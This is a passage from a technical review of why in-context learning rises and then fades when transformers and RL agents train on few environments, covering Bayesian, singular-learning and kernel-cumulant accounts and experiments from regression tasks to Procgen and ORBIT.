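where β₀ is the random starting value of β. With memorising, copying appears once the running total of 2c₁ over time reaches this same value. If the network memorises everything first, the total levels off below it and copying never appears. More items take longer to memorise, so the final total grows with their number K, roughly as K^0.7. Setting it equal to t gives a threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. When Nguyen and Reddy measured the threshold at different context lengths, they found an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context therefore multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7.

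The equations also explain why training runs close to the threshold end so differently. The total of 2c₁ rises steeply at first and then levels off at a plateau. It usually reaches a required value below the plateau early, while the curve is still steep, but never reaches one slightly above it, so small differences in β₀ determine the outcome. Among about 250 runs with close to 10,000 items, most either learned to copy fairly early or had not learned it when the run ended, with few in between. Gibson and colleagues later saw a similar split among models trained on 94 Markov chains.

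Another successful prediction is that the mix of labels affects whether models learn to copy. In a random context, one label usually occurs slightly more often and is slightly more likely to be right. This weak hint pushes w in the right direction at the start of training. When Nguyen and Reddy removed the hint by putting exactly 50 of each label in every context, many more models failed to learn to copy.

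### Why copying fades in one theory and persists in another

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying lasts indefinitely unless something actively shrinks the attention weights. Once copying works, the loss is approximately

L = c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty on w, and c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the feedforward network memorises. Without a penalty, w keeps growing. With one, w settles where we^w = c₃/λ. For λ = 0.001, this gives w = 5.2 when c₃ is 1, but only 0.57 when c₃ has fallen to 0.001. The penalty stays the same while the benefit of copying disappears. The decline is slow because copying leaves few errors for the feedforward network to learn from.

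The full one-layer transformer behaved the same way, and copying faded only when the penalty was heavier on attention than on the feedforward network. That agrees with part of the 2023 evidence, in which weight decay protected in-context learning when applied to the feedforward blocks but not when applied to attention. But Singh and colleagues also saw in-context learning fade with no penalty, which this theory doesn't explain.

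The difference may come from the tasks. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the query is an exact copy of an item in the context, and copying also persisted in the Omniglot experiments under that condition. When the query and the context item are different drawings of the same character, copying leaves a small error that stored labels can remove, so training favors replacing it even without a penalty.

### From characters to whole rules

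These experiments use artificial sequences and a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters. The ability that fades, attaching a new label to an image, is also much simpler than estimating a cart-pole's gravity from its motion.

An experiment in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) more closely resembles training on environments. Each sequence contains 30 labelled points in three dimensions, and a single rule, defined by five vectors, determines which of five labels each point gets. The model trains on a limited number of rules and is tested on new ones. With two training rules, a one-layer transformer with a feedforward network relied on memory almost from the start. With four, eight or 16, its accuracy on new rules rose and then fell. With 512 or 2,048, that accuracy largely lasted. In the run with 16 rules, accuracy on those rules kept improving while accuracy on new ones fell, as it did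 with the four cart-poles.

This model was simple enough for the experimenters to compare its attention weights directly with a known solution that fits a rule to the examples in the context. The weights resembled that solution at the peak but no longer did by the end of training. Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one. If so, such a change may not require separate circuits.

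## Why training reaches the general solution first and then leaves it

Memorising lowers the training loss, which explains why long training ends there but not why a model first learns to predict unseen environments well. One explanation is that the general solution is simpler, and that this advantage lasts until the model has seen enough data to outweigh it. Turnbull and Simon instead treat the general solution as an unfinished version of the memorising one. A third explanation is that a model starts with whatever is easiest to learn, which can also be memorising. The three explanations overlap, but they imply different ways to delay the decline in generalisation.

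### Training as a change in the odds

Wurgaft and colleagues use Bayes' rule at two levels. Within a sequence, the rule gives the probability of each environment, as in the two predictors described earlier. During training, it gives the probability of each predictor. They claim only that a network produces outputs as if it calculated these probabilities.

Call the memorising predictor M, the generalising predictor G and the training data S. Then

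P(M | S) / P(G | S) = [P(S | M) / P(S | G)] × [P(M) / P(G)].

The first ratio on the right compares the likelihood of the training data under the two predictors, and the second compares their priors.

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the data. M's loss on sequences from the training environments is lower by an average of ΔL per sequence. For an ideal learner, the logarithm of the first ratio would therefore be N × ΔL after N sequences. Networks use data less efficiently, and their loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training, with diminishing returns. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace N with γN^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.

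The second ratio uses a starting probability for each predictor, proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the predictor. K can't be computed exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's Python code, along with any tables it needs, using four methods and taking the smallest file. The generalising predictor needs only a little code, but the memorising predictor also needs a table of all the training environments, so its file grows with the number of environments.

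Taking logarithms of both sides gives the log odds, η:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on M. That weight is 12% at η = −2, 50% at η = 0 and 88% at η = 2. Early in training, the first term is small and the complexity term keeps η negative, so the general solution dominates. The first term keeps growing and eventually exceeds the complexity term, so M gets most of the weight.

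### What the three fitted parameters do

The losses and file sizes are calculated, so the only parameters to fit are α, β and γ. α controls how fast the returns from training diminish, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ controls how much the network learns from a given amount of training.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, regression and a version of the item-and-label task. For each combination of settings, they fitted the three parameters to the outputs of transformers from 11 training runs, each with between four and 4,096 environments. They used 80% of the combinations of training time and number of environments for the fit and kept the rest to check it.

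Across 72 such tests, the formula matched the transformers closely. On average, it accounted for 97% of the variance in their predictions in regression. The average rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. The weight on M also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with a direct measure, not used in the fit, of how close the transformers were to each predictor.

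These numbers are limited evidence about causes. They describe predictions on sequences from the training environments, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave unseen environments for later work. The formula also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, before the network resembles a mixture of the two predictors. Finally, the fit treats γ as a constant, although the derivation of γ divides by a predictor's average loss, which differs between M and G and changes with the number of environments.

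We would also expect a close fit from any process that moves predictions smoothly from G to M. For example, wider feedforward layers made the transformers memorise more, and the fitted β fell accordingly. The lower β captures the effect of width in the formula but doesn't explain why wider networks penalise complexity less.

### How fast the time to memorise grows

Setting η to zero gives the point at which the two predictors have equal weight:

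N\* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding environments lengthens the table and shrinks ΔL. Both changes raise N\*, and the exponent magnifies their effect. If α is 0.5, and doubling the number of environments doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL, then the fraction in brackets becomes four times as large and N\* becomes 16 times as large. As ΔL approaches zero, N\* grows without limit.

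In the urn experiments, the time to memorise grew faster than the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller sets. They lowered the learning rate during these runs, which helped the models memorise within a feasible time. But the benefit faded, and the last two models memorised later than the formula predicted. A falling learning rate can delay any late change, so these runs are stronger evidence that the growth is faster than proportional early on than they are of its exact form.

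Other studies found different growth rates, partly because they timed different events:

| Source | What it timed | Growth with the number of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | The step closest to ridge regression | To the power 0.47, up to 1,024 vectors |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The step halfway between the two predictors | Faster than proportional |
| Gibson and colleagues | From the induction head to clear signs of memorising | Towards infinity near 7,000 chains |
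| Cagnetta and Christensen | The amount of data at which memorising sets in | Proportional |

The first two results are compatible, because a model can start to drift early but take a long time to get halfway. The second and fourth, both about urns, are harder to reconcile. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best network size in each case, while the urn runs with 256 and 512 environments used the same architecture, which may explain the difference.

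The results also disagree about large sets of environments. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more training only brought models closer to the general solution. But in the urn experiments, even models trained on many environments moved slowly towards memorising.

### Complexity as room to move the weights

A few months earlier, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar explanation using a different method. They used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which is roughly the number of parameters a solution uses. They estimate λ by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording how much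 the loss rises. If many changes don't raise the loss, λ is low.

With n samples, a Bayesian learner scores a solution by

n × loss + λ × ln n,

and a lower score is better. The penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so a more accurate solution eventually wins. Suppose memorising has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a λ that is higher by 100. It takes the lead once n / ln n exceeds 10,000, at about 117,000 samples. If the loss advantage is only 0.005, that happens at about 248,000.

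Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the regression problem, using sets of 1 to 32,768 vectors and, for comparison, an unlimited supply. Models trained on the smallest sets went almost directly to memorising. With 16 to 128 vectors, error on new vectors fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising predictor. With 362 or more, models came to match ridge regression and continued to match it.

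To follow the route in between, they recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the main ways these predictions varied. One of the two largest patterns of variation lined up with the difference between ridge and the memorising predictor, although the analysis had used neither. On a map of these two patterns, models with few vectors moved straight towards memorising, and with more vectors the path bent further towards ridge first. The two patterns explained only 27.5% of the variation, so the map leaves out much of what changed.

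The complexity estimates partly support the theory. Among models that ended up memorising, λ rose with the number of vectors, and it passed the value for ridge at about the number where the rise and fall began. But above 32 vectors λ stopped rising, even though the models had more to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those models only approximated the memorising predictor.

The paper's theory also predicts that every model eventually leaves the ridge solution, but the models above the threshold did not. The paper lists four possible reasons without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and differences between Bayesian inference and gradient training.

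### An unfinished memorising solution

Turnbull and Simon explain the same sequence without a contest between two solutions. Their idea already works in the earlier example with stored slopes of −1 and +1, three points at x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. If s is the sum of the three y values, the memorising estimate of the slope is

tanh(4s),

an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Now suppose that a learner has so far managed to fit only a straight line to this curve. On data from the two training slopes, the best line is

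s / 3.25,

which is exactly the ridge formula. For an unseen slope of 2 and noise-free points, s is 6. The line gives 1.85, and the finished curve gives 1.

The two formulas agree because the best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. The slopes −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, as does the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. The learner generalises here because it hasn't yet learned how its two slopes differ from that distribution.

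For the full regression problem, Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel regression, which learns only how much weight to give each of its fixed features. With the kernels they studied, it learns simple polynomial features first and needs more data for those of higher degree. The degree counts how many input values a term multiplies together. This produces three phases:

| Phase | What the model has learned | Error on new vectors |
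|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average training vector, which it applies to every sequence | High |
| 2 | An estimate of the current vector from the examples in the context | Lowest |
| 3 | Terms of higher degree, which pull the estimate towards stored vectors | Rises towards that of the memorising predictor |

The important term in the second phase is

(Σᵢ yᵢ**x**ᵢ) · **x**,

where **x** is the new input. It has degree three because it multiplies a y, a component of its **x**ᵢ and a component of the new **x**. With many examples, the sum in brackets points roughly in the direction of the true vector. Ridge also corrects for how the inputs happen to be spread, but in a long context that spread hardly varies, so multiplying by a constant does nearly as well.

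The degree-three solution approximates ridge well only when the context length L is large compared with the dimension d. The term recovers on average a share of about L / (L + d + 1) of the true vector, which is 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions and 96% for 96 examples in three.

The measurements on exact kernels stop at about 50,000 sequences because larger calculations need too much memory, so the later rise in error for the 16 vectors mentioned earlier is a theoretical prediction. To reach the third phase in practice, Turnbull and Simon used random-features networks, which train only the last layer and leave the first at its random starting weights. With eight training vectors in four dimensions, error on new vectors fell between roughly 100,000 and a million sequences and rose again after about ten million.

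### What cumulants measure

Cumulants are a series of statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. In several dimensions, the second is the covariance, which also measures how the components vary together. The third measures lopsidedness. The fourth, often called kurtosis, shows whether extreme values are more or less common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. In a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero.

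The slopes −1 and +1 have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and, because they are symmetric, a third cumulant of 0. They first differ from the normal distribution in their fourth cumulant, which is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance, or 1 − 3 = −2.

In the kernel theory, each higher cumulant takes full effect at a higher degree, the second at degree three, the third at degree five and the fourth at degree seven. A model that has learned only up to degree three has used the mean and covariance of its training vectors. If these match the broad distribution, the model has not yet learned anything specific to its training set.

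This also helps explain why more environments help. In a random sample of vectors, the entries of the higher cumulants shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of vectors, so quadrupling the number of vectors halves them. The higher-degree terms can then contribute less. But a carefully chosen small set could have the same effect as a large random one.

### Four vectors, and 256 without kurtosis

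Turnbull and Simon took this to an extreme with four training vectors in three dimensions. They adjusted the vectors to have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction, which forces four vectors onto the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A random-features network trained on them began to generalise after about a million sequences. It predicted new vectors almost perfectly, and after nearly a billion sequences it still hadn't memorised the four training vectors.

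This run is a counterexample to the idea that four environments are always too few to learn a general rule. But it is a single run of a network that learns high-degree terms very slowly, and the context held 96 examples, far more than needed to determine three unknown numbers. The theory still predicts memorising with enough data. A matching run with four ordinary random vectors would show how much of the delay comes from the choice of vectors and how much from the slow network.

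The transformers that Turnbull and Simon trained on 256 vectors are closer to the models in other experiments, because they can change their internal features during training. They had 12 layers and trained for 300,000 steps at a constant learning rate on eight-dimensional vectors. Every set of vectors had a mean of zero and the same covariance.

One set was otherwise random. The other two contained every vector and its negative, which makes the third and all other odd cumulants zero. The experimenters reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its starting value in one of these sets and almost to zero in the other.

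All three models first came close to ridge regression. The model trained with a reduced fourth cumulant memorised later than the one trained on random vectors, and the model trained without a fourth cumulant kept generalising until training ended. All three were trained on the same number of vectors, so that number alone can't explain the differences.

While adjusting the vectors, the procedure pushed the sixth cumulant towards zero as well as the fourth, so some of the delay may come from the sixth. This fits the broader claim that models memorise through the ways their training set differs from a normal distribution, but it makes the role of any single statistic less certain.

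### When memory comes first

The general solution doesn't always come first. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, found settings in which models relied on their weights early and on the context later. They compare learning from context to the way a water flea grows a protective helmet when it detects predators, and learning in weights to genetic change over generations. In evolutionary theory, responses like the flea's are useful when conditions change and reliable cues are available, while genetic change is useful when conditions stay the same.

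In one task, a model saw ten points from a sine wave and predicted another point. The wave's height and phase drifted during training, so the model could either store an approximate current wave in its weights or work out the wave from the ten points. To see which it did, the experimenters gave it points from a different wave and checked whether its prediction matched that wave or the stored one. With moderate drift, the models first relied on the stored wave and only later on the points.

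In the other task, models labelled handwritten characters as 0 or 1, with a matching example in the context. With all 1,623 characters and stable labels, they first used the context, then gradually came to rely on memory. But when the context labels were always correct, models still relied more on the context than on memory after 50,000 steps.

Ku and colleagues explain which method models start with by how hard each one is to learn. They trained models in conditions where only one method worked well and added up the loss over the whole run, so a method that models learn quickly gets a low total. In both tasks, models started with the method that had the lower total, which was using the context for characters and memory for sine waves.

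They then made memorising easier by reducing the number of characters to 100. The order reversed, with models relying on memory first and later switching to the context. Labels in this experiment changed on average once every 2,000 steps, so memorised labels kept going out of date. This is better evidence than the two original tasks, because the order changed within one task. But with fewer characters, each one also appears more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of easier memorising.

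These results concern a single rule or set of labels that changes during training, rather than a fixed collection of environments. But they agree with what happens when such a collection is very small. Carroll and colleagues' regression models went almost directly to memorising when they had only a few vectors, and Gibson and colleagues found no proper general phase below about 94 Markov chains.

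### Why grokking goes the other way

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a rule that works for new ones. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network trains on part of the addition table and at first gets the missing entries wrong. With much more training, it finds an algorithm that fills them in.

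Carroll and colleagues point out that when a model trains on a few fixed environments, the general solution has a higher loss than the memorising one, so further training can reduce the loss by shifting the model towards memorisation. In grokking, by contrast, memorised answers and the general algorithm fit the training examples equally well, so a late switch to the algorithm doesn't raise the loss.

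The early part of grokking is a problem for accounts based on simplicity. The rule for modular addition is shorter than a table of answers, yet the network learns the table first. Carroll and colleagues concede that their basic trade-off doesn't explain moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, although they think the smaller terms they left out of the formula might.

A rule can be short and still be hard for gradient training to find, so program length is an unreliable guide to what a network will learn first. In the regression and urn tasks, the general solution is both short and quick to learn, so those experiments can't show which property matters. The sine-wave task partly separates them, because the general procedure for fitting a wave takes the network longer to learn than one approximate wave.

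### Can linear attention show the rise and fall?

Turnbull and Simon argue that linear attention, a simplified form that theorists often study, can't show transience because it can't represent the memorising predictor. In its basic one-layer form, linear attention multiplies the sum of yᵢ**x**ᵢ by a trainable matrix and the new input. This is the degree-three term from above, so the model can reach the second phase but not the third.

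*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* seems to contradict this. It analyses one layer of linear attention with ten-dimensional vectors and finds that the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are ten training tasks, but falls steadily when there are 100.

However, each of these tasks has only one training sequence. The model has 110 trainable weights and sees the same ten sequences at every step, so it can fit their answers almost exactly without storing any regression vectors. All weights start at zero, so the model initially predicts zero for everything, and by the end of training it does worse on new tasks than if it still predicted zero. The paper doesn't report an earlier period of improvement. This is ordinary overfitting to ten examples, and it doesn't conflict with the claim about transience.

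A direct test would keep ten vectors fixed and draw new sequences from them at every step. Turnbull and Simon's argument rules out a late move to the memorising predictor in that case, but error on new vectors could still rise because the matrix can adapt to the directions in which the ten vectors vary.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Two results show that a model can reach the general solution and then leave it without competition between separate circuits. The random-features networks do this even though their fixed features prevent them from building new circuits. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same pattern on the urn task in one-layer transformers, which don't form the induction heads that compete with memory in other experiments.

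Circuits still affect the timing in networks that have them. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head, memorising won with about twice as many Markov chains as before. An account based only on program length and the statistics of the chains would not have predicted this, because neither had changed. The race account describes how a particular network moves between solutions, while the other accounts are meant to explain why so many kinds of model make that move.

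The 256-vector experiment is the best evidence so far on whether the number of environments or their statistics matters. The set with a reduced fourth cumulant and the set with none had the same number of vectors and the same symmetry, so compressed tables of the two should be about the same size. The memorising predictor's loss also differed only slightly between them. The formula for N\* would therefore predict that both models switch to memorising at about the same time, unless its fitted parameters differed, but only one model memorised.

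This is evidence against using compressed file size to measure complexity, and weaker evidence against the general idea of a trade-off. Some tables may be harder for a network to learn than others of the same length. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the simple link between program length and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that how close the training tasks are to a normal distribution matters, and that how many there are does not. Their transformer runs all used 256 vectors, so those runs can't show that the number doesn't matter. An experimenter could test this by training the same transformer on 128 and on 512 vectors, once with an ordinary fourth cumulant and once with a near-zero one at each size. If the number matters mainly through its effect on the statistics, the two near-zero sets should take about equally long to memorise. If the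 size of the table matters in its own right, the set of 512 should take much longer. Repeating all four runs with a slower general circuit would show how much the race between generalising and memorising adds.

It is less clear how this applies to cart-poles, where the general solution isn't a simple polynomial and nobody has measured the relevant statistics. The underfitting account does suggest one test. Four cart-poles can differ in at most three independent directions, while their physics has four parameters (gravity, cart mass, pole mass and pole length). If the early checkpoint generalises as the regression models do, it should adapt to new cart-poles that differ from the original four only in those directions, and fail on those that differ in the remaining direction.

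## Agents trained by reinforcement learning on few environments

The cart-pole and maze models only predict what will happen next, but an agent also has to choose actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns to choose them by trial and error from a reward, such as points in a game. Its actions also determine what it sees, so over-training can keep it from finding evidence that an environment is new. A cart-pole model receives a record of the new cart-pole's motion regardless of what it has memorised, but an agent that treats a new maze as a familiar one may never enter the corridor that would show the difference.

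### Doing badly at first and failing to improve

An agent can do badly in a new environment from its first step, or it can fail to improve there over repeated attempts. Only the failure to improve can be a loss of in-context learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes in-context RL as improving at a new task as the context grows, while the weights stay fixed. The context is the agent's record of its observations, actions and rewards, often over several attempts. Many agents keep no such record. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts agents that behave the same way in every environment with agents that infer from their history which environment they are in. The first kind doesn't learn in context, so its poor performance in a new environment can't be a loss of that ability.

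Suppose a machine has ten levers, one of which always pays out, and each attempt is a single pull. Each environment is a machine with a different winning lever. A general agent tries new levers until it wins, then sticks with the winner. A specialised agent trained only on machines where lever 1, 2 or 3 wins, so it does the same with those three levers and never touches the others. A third agent has no memory and pulls a lever at random. Their chances of winning on a given attempt are:

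| Agent | Machine | Attempt 1 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Specialised | Seen | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Specialised | Unseen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No memory | Any | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In a plot of these chances against the attempt number, the curve's starting height shows how well an agent does before it has any information about the machine, and the rise shows in-context learning. For longer tasks, researchers plot the return, the total reward from one attempt. The specialised agent's curve stays flat on unseen machines because the agent never pulls the winning lever, so its context never contains the evidence it needs.

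Showing that training destroyed an ability requires curves from several checkpoints. If in-context learning fades, the curve for unseen environments rises at an early checkpoint and is flatter at a later one, while the curve for seen environments still rises. The curves also have to show success on each attempt separately, because the share of machines on which an agent has won at least once goes up through luck alone. Even the agent without memory reaches 65% on that measure after ten pulls.

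Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, measured how agents improved over repeated attempts in the same room. On each attempt, the agent had to find a hidden key in the dark and then a door. In rooms they had never seen, agents succeeded about 15% of the time on the first attempt and more than 80% on the ninth. An agent that lost its memory every 32 steps reached only two doors in 500 steps, while an agent of the same design that kept its memory reached 29. When the experimenters replaced an agent's memory with one from a different room, the agent behaved as if it were in that room, which shows that it was using the context.

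The same experiments show that an agent's performance can fall during a task for reasons other than memorisation. In one test, agents stayed in the same maze for 4,000 steps, eight times as long as any training task. By the end, an agent that kept its full history reached less than one goal per 500 steps, while one with a small, regularly rewritten memory reached about 27. The full-history agent had a much longer context than it had trained on, so its decline doesn't mean that it had memorised its training mazes. All these results come from final checkpoints.

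### Training levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Research on agents and few environments began mostly with the first kind of failure. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number, so experimenters can make as many as they like. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested the agents on new levels. They did the same with randomly generated mazes, using up to 256,000 of them. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with the better of two image-processing networks:

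| Training levels | CoinRun, seen | CoinRun, unseen | Mazes, seen | Mazes, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The CoinRun agents had no memory of earlier images. Each image included the character's speed, so they could act on the current image alone. They could not learn in context, so over-training could not have removed that ability. The gap between seen and unseen levels comes entirely from the policy they learned in training, which worked less well on unseen levels from the first step.

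The mazes are a less clear case. They measured up to 25 by 25 squares, and the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch around it. It had a memory to track where it had been. Agents had to train on far more mazes than CoinRun levels before they did as well on unseen ones as on those seen in training. Part of the gap between seen and unseen mazes could come from agents learning a new maze's layout badly while walking through it. But the experimenters recorded only whether the agent reached the goal in time, which doesn't separate poor learning from poor first moves.

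A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones. Agents with memory again did about as well as those without, so the standard games are of little use for studying in-context learning. The paper also plots scores on unseen levels throughout training, which few studies of environment number do. But since these agents barely need memory, a decline in those scores would again mean that they played worse from the first step of a level, not that they had stopped learning from context.

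In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels themselves. This differs from the regression experiments, where fewer environments always make a lower training loss possible. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to teach skills that the hard ones require. An agent trained on few levels may never find the reward in some of them, which leaves it no solution to memorise for those levels.

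### Memorising when the input identifies the task

An agent with a memory may still learn to ignore it. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in meta-learning systems, which receive a few examples of each new task. In one experiment, the system must estimate from an image how far an object has turned from its standard position. For an unfamiliar object, it can learn the standard position only from the examples. But the training set contained just 50 objects, so a network could recognise each one and recall its standard position from its weights. It could then answer every training question without using the examples, and would fail on new objects.

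Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. ŷ\* is the prediction, D the examples, x\* the new input and θ the weights. When I is zero, changing the examples doesn't change the prediction. This is harmful only if the right answer depends on the examples.

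Memorisation greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks. One method tested, the conditional neural process, summarises the examples and keeps its weights fixed, so it learns in context. Its mean squared error on 15 new objects was 8.48, compared with 2.89 when a penalty was applied to the information stored in the weights. In another test, each handwritten character kept the same label throughout training. MAML, a method that adapts by adjusting its weights to the examples, then labelled 7.8% of new characters correctly when given one example of each. Guessing among the 20 labels would give 5%. With the penalty, MAML reached 83.3%.

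As with few regression vectors, memorising gave a lower training error than using the examples. In the rotation task, runs ended up either memorising or using the examples, depending partly on the learning rate and the random start. The published results compare the runs at the end of training, so they don't show whether a system first learned to use its examples and later stopped.

The over-trained cart-pole model still uses its context, so it is closer to the learner overfitting that Rajendran and colleagues describe than to complete memorisation. An agent could memorise completely if every training maze has its own wall colours, because it can recall the route as soon as it sees the walls and has no reason to learn to explore. If the mazes all look alike, the agent could show learner overfitting instead, because it has to explore a little, but only enough to identify which memorised maze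 it is in.

### From 100 to 128,000 random tasks

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* reports the agent experiment closest to the cart-pole comparison, tracking performance on seen and unseen environments during training. Each environment has 16 states and five actions, with random rules for where each action leads and what reward it earns. The experimenters made four training sets from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 environments. Every set had 128,000 sequences, so only the number of environments differed.

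They measured in-context learning by how much the model's error falls within a sequence:

gain = 1 − Lₜ / L₀

L₀ is the loss at the start of the sequence and Lₜ is the loss after t steps of context. The gain measures how much the model improves with context, so a model that doesn't learn from context has a gain of zero, however good or bad its first action is.

| Training environments | Best gain on unseen environments | Training step at which it occurred | Context needed for 80% gain on unseen environments |
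|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 2,000 | Never reached |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | 14,000 | Never reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 72,000 | 3,900 steps |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 80,000 or later | 5,100 steps |

When agents were trained on up to 10,000 environments, their in-context learning on unseen environments peaked and then declined, while their performance on the environments they had trained on kept improving. A tenfold increase in the number of environments delayed the peak by a factor of seven, and a second tenfold increase delayed it by a further factor of five. In the regression experiments, a tenfold increase delayed the peak by a factor of about three.

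Repeated sequences probably didn't cause the earliest decline. The model with 100 environments peaked after about 80,000 sequences, assuming these runs used the same batch size as the paper's main model (40 sequences per step). That is less than one pass through the training set, but the model had already seen each environment hundreds of times.

The evidence that a strong ability develops and later disappears is weaker than the word "transient" suggests. With 100 or 1,000 environments, the model never learned much from the context of an unseen one, so there was little ability to lose. With 10,000 environments it did learn well, but its performance peaked at step 72,000 of an 80,000-step run, which left only 8,000 steps to observe a decline. The experimenters also stopped some runs once performance on unseen environments began to deteriorate, which saved computation but left the rest of the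 decline unmeasured.

The training was also imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The model learned to copy the best action in each state, which the experimenters could calculate because they knew the rules. The test measured how well it predicted the best actions in recorded sequences, so it shows whether the model can use informative context but not whether it would gather that context itself. For the main model, the loss on recorded sequences followed the same trend as the return when the model acted on its own. The loss is therefore a reasonable substitute for the return, though the over-trained models may behave differently.

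Models trained on more environments also adapted more slowly. On environments seen in training, the model trained on 100 environments needed 880 steps of context to reach a gain of 80%, while the model trained on 128,000 needed 5,200. The memorising model would therefore come first in a short test on familiar environments, so the experimenters recommend judging agents by their performance at the end of a long context.

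The kind of environment mattered too. The main model, trained on a larger set of these random environments, reached 95.3% of the best possible score on new ones with 16 states. The same design, trained on Garnet, a simpler family of random environments, reached 99.0% on a 16-state Garnet task but only 47.8% on the harder kind. On a simplified pendulum at moderate gravity, the main model scored 91.8% and the Garnet model scored zero.

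### ORBIT: a language model trained on five games

A language model starts a new task with much more prior knowledge than an agent trained from scratch. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether RL could teach such a model to learn from its own attempts. Their method, ORBIT, trains the model on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on two other games, a maze in which the model sees only its immediate surroundings and Mastermind, in which it guesses a hidden sequence from feedback.

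The model plays each puzzle three times. The hidden word or maze stays the same, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the context. Its reward is the number of attempts that succeed, so it can pay to spend the first attempt gathering information. For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained the same model on the same five games but rewarded each attempt on its own. The table gives success on the third attempt for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters:

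| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 22% | 27% |
| RL on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose from attempt to attempt in both games. The model trained on single attempts did better than the base model at first, but then levelled off or got worse. On the third attempt at Mastermind, it scored six percentage points below the base model. Ordinary RL may have weakened an ability the base model already had, but with only 256 puzzles, the difference could also be chance.

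After a failed first attempt, the model trained with ORBIT visited 4.7 new states on its second, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with ordinary RL on single attempts and 1.6 for the base model. Ordinary RL therefore accounts for most of the increase over the base model. Larger models trained with ORBIT gained most on the third attempt and little on the first, which again suggests learning from context more than better opening moves. The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models at the time.

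The five training games had 512 puzzles each. If an environment is a fixed source of rules, each hidden word or minefield counts as one, and the model trained on 2,560 environments of five types. The result therefore may not show that five environments can be enough. The base model had also probably read about Mastermind, a well-known game, during pretraining, even though ORBIT's training left it out.

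The run was also too short to show over-training. It had 100 training steps, each with 64 attempted sequences, four per puzzle. That makes about 1,600 puzzle draws, and the model saw each puzzle less than once on average. Lin and colleagues didn't vary the number of games or puzzles, and they list more environments as a next step.

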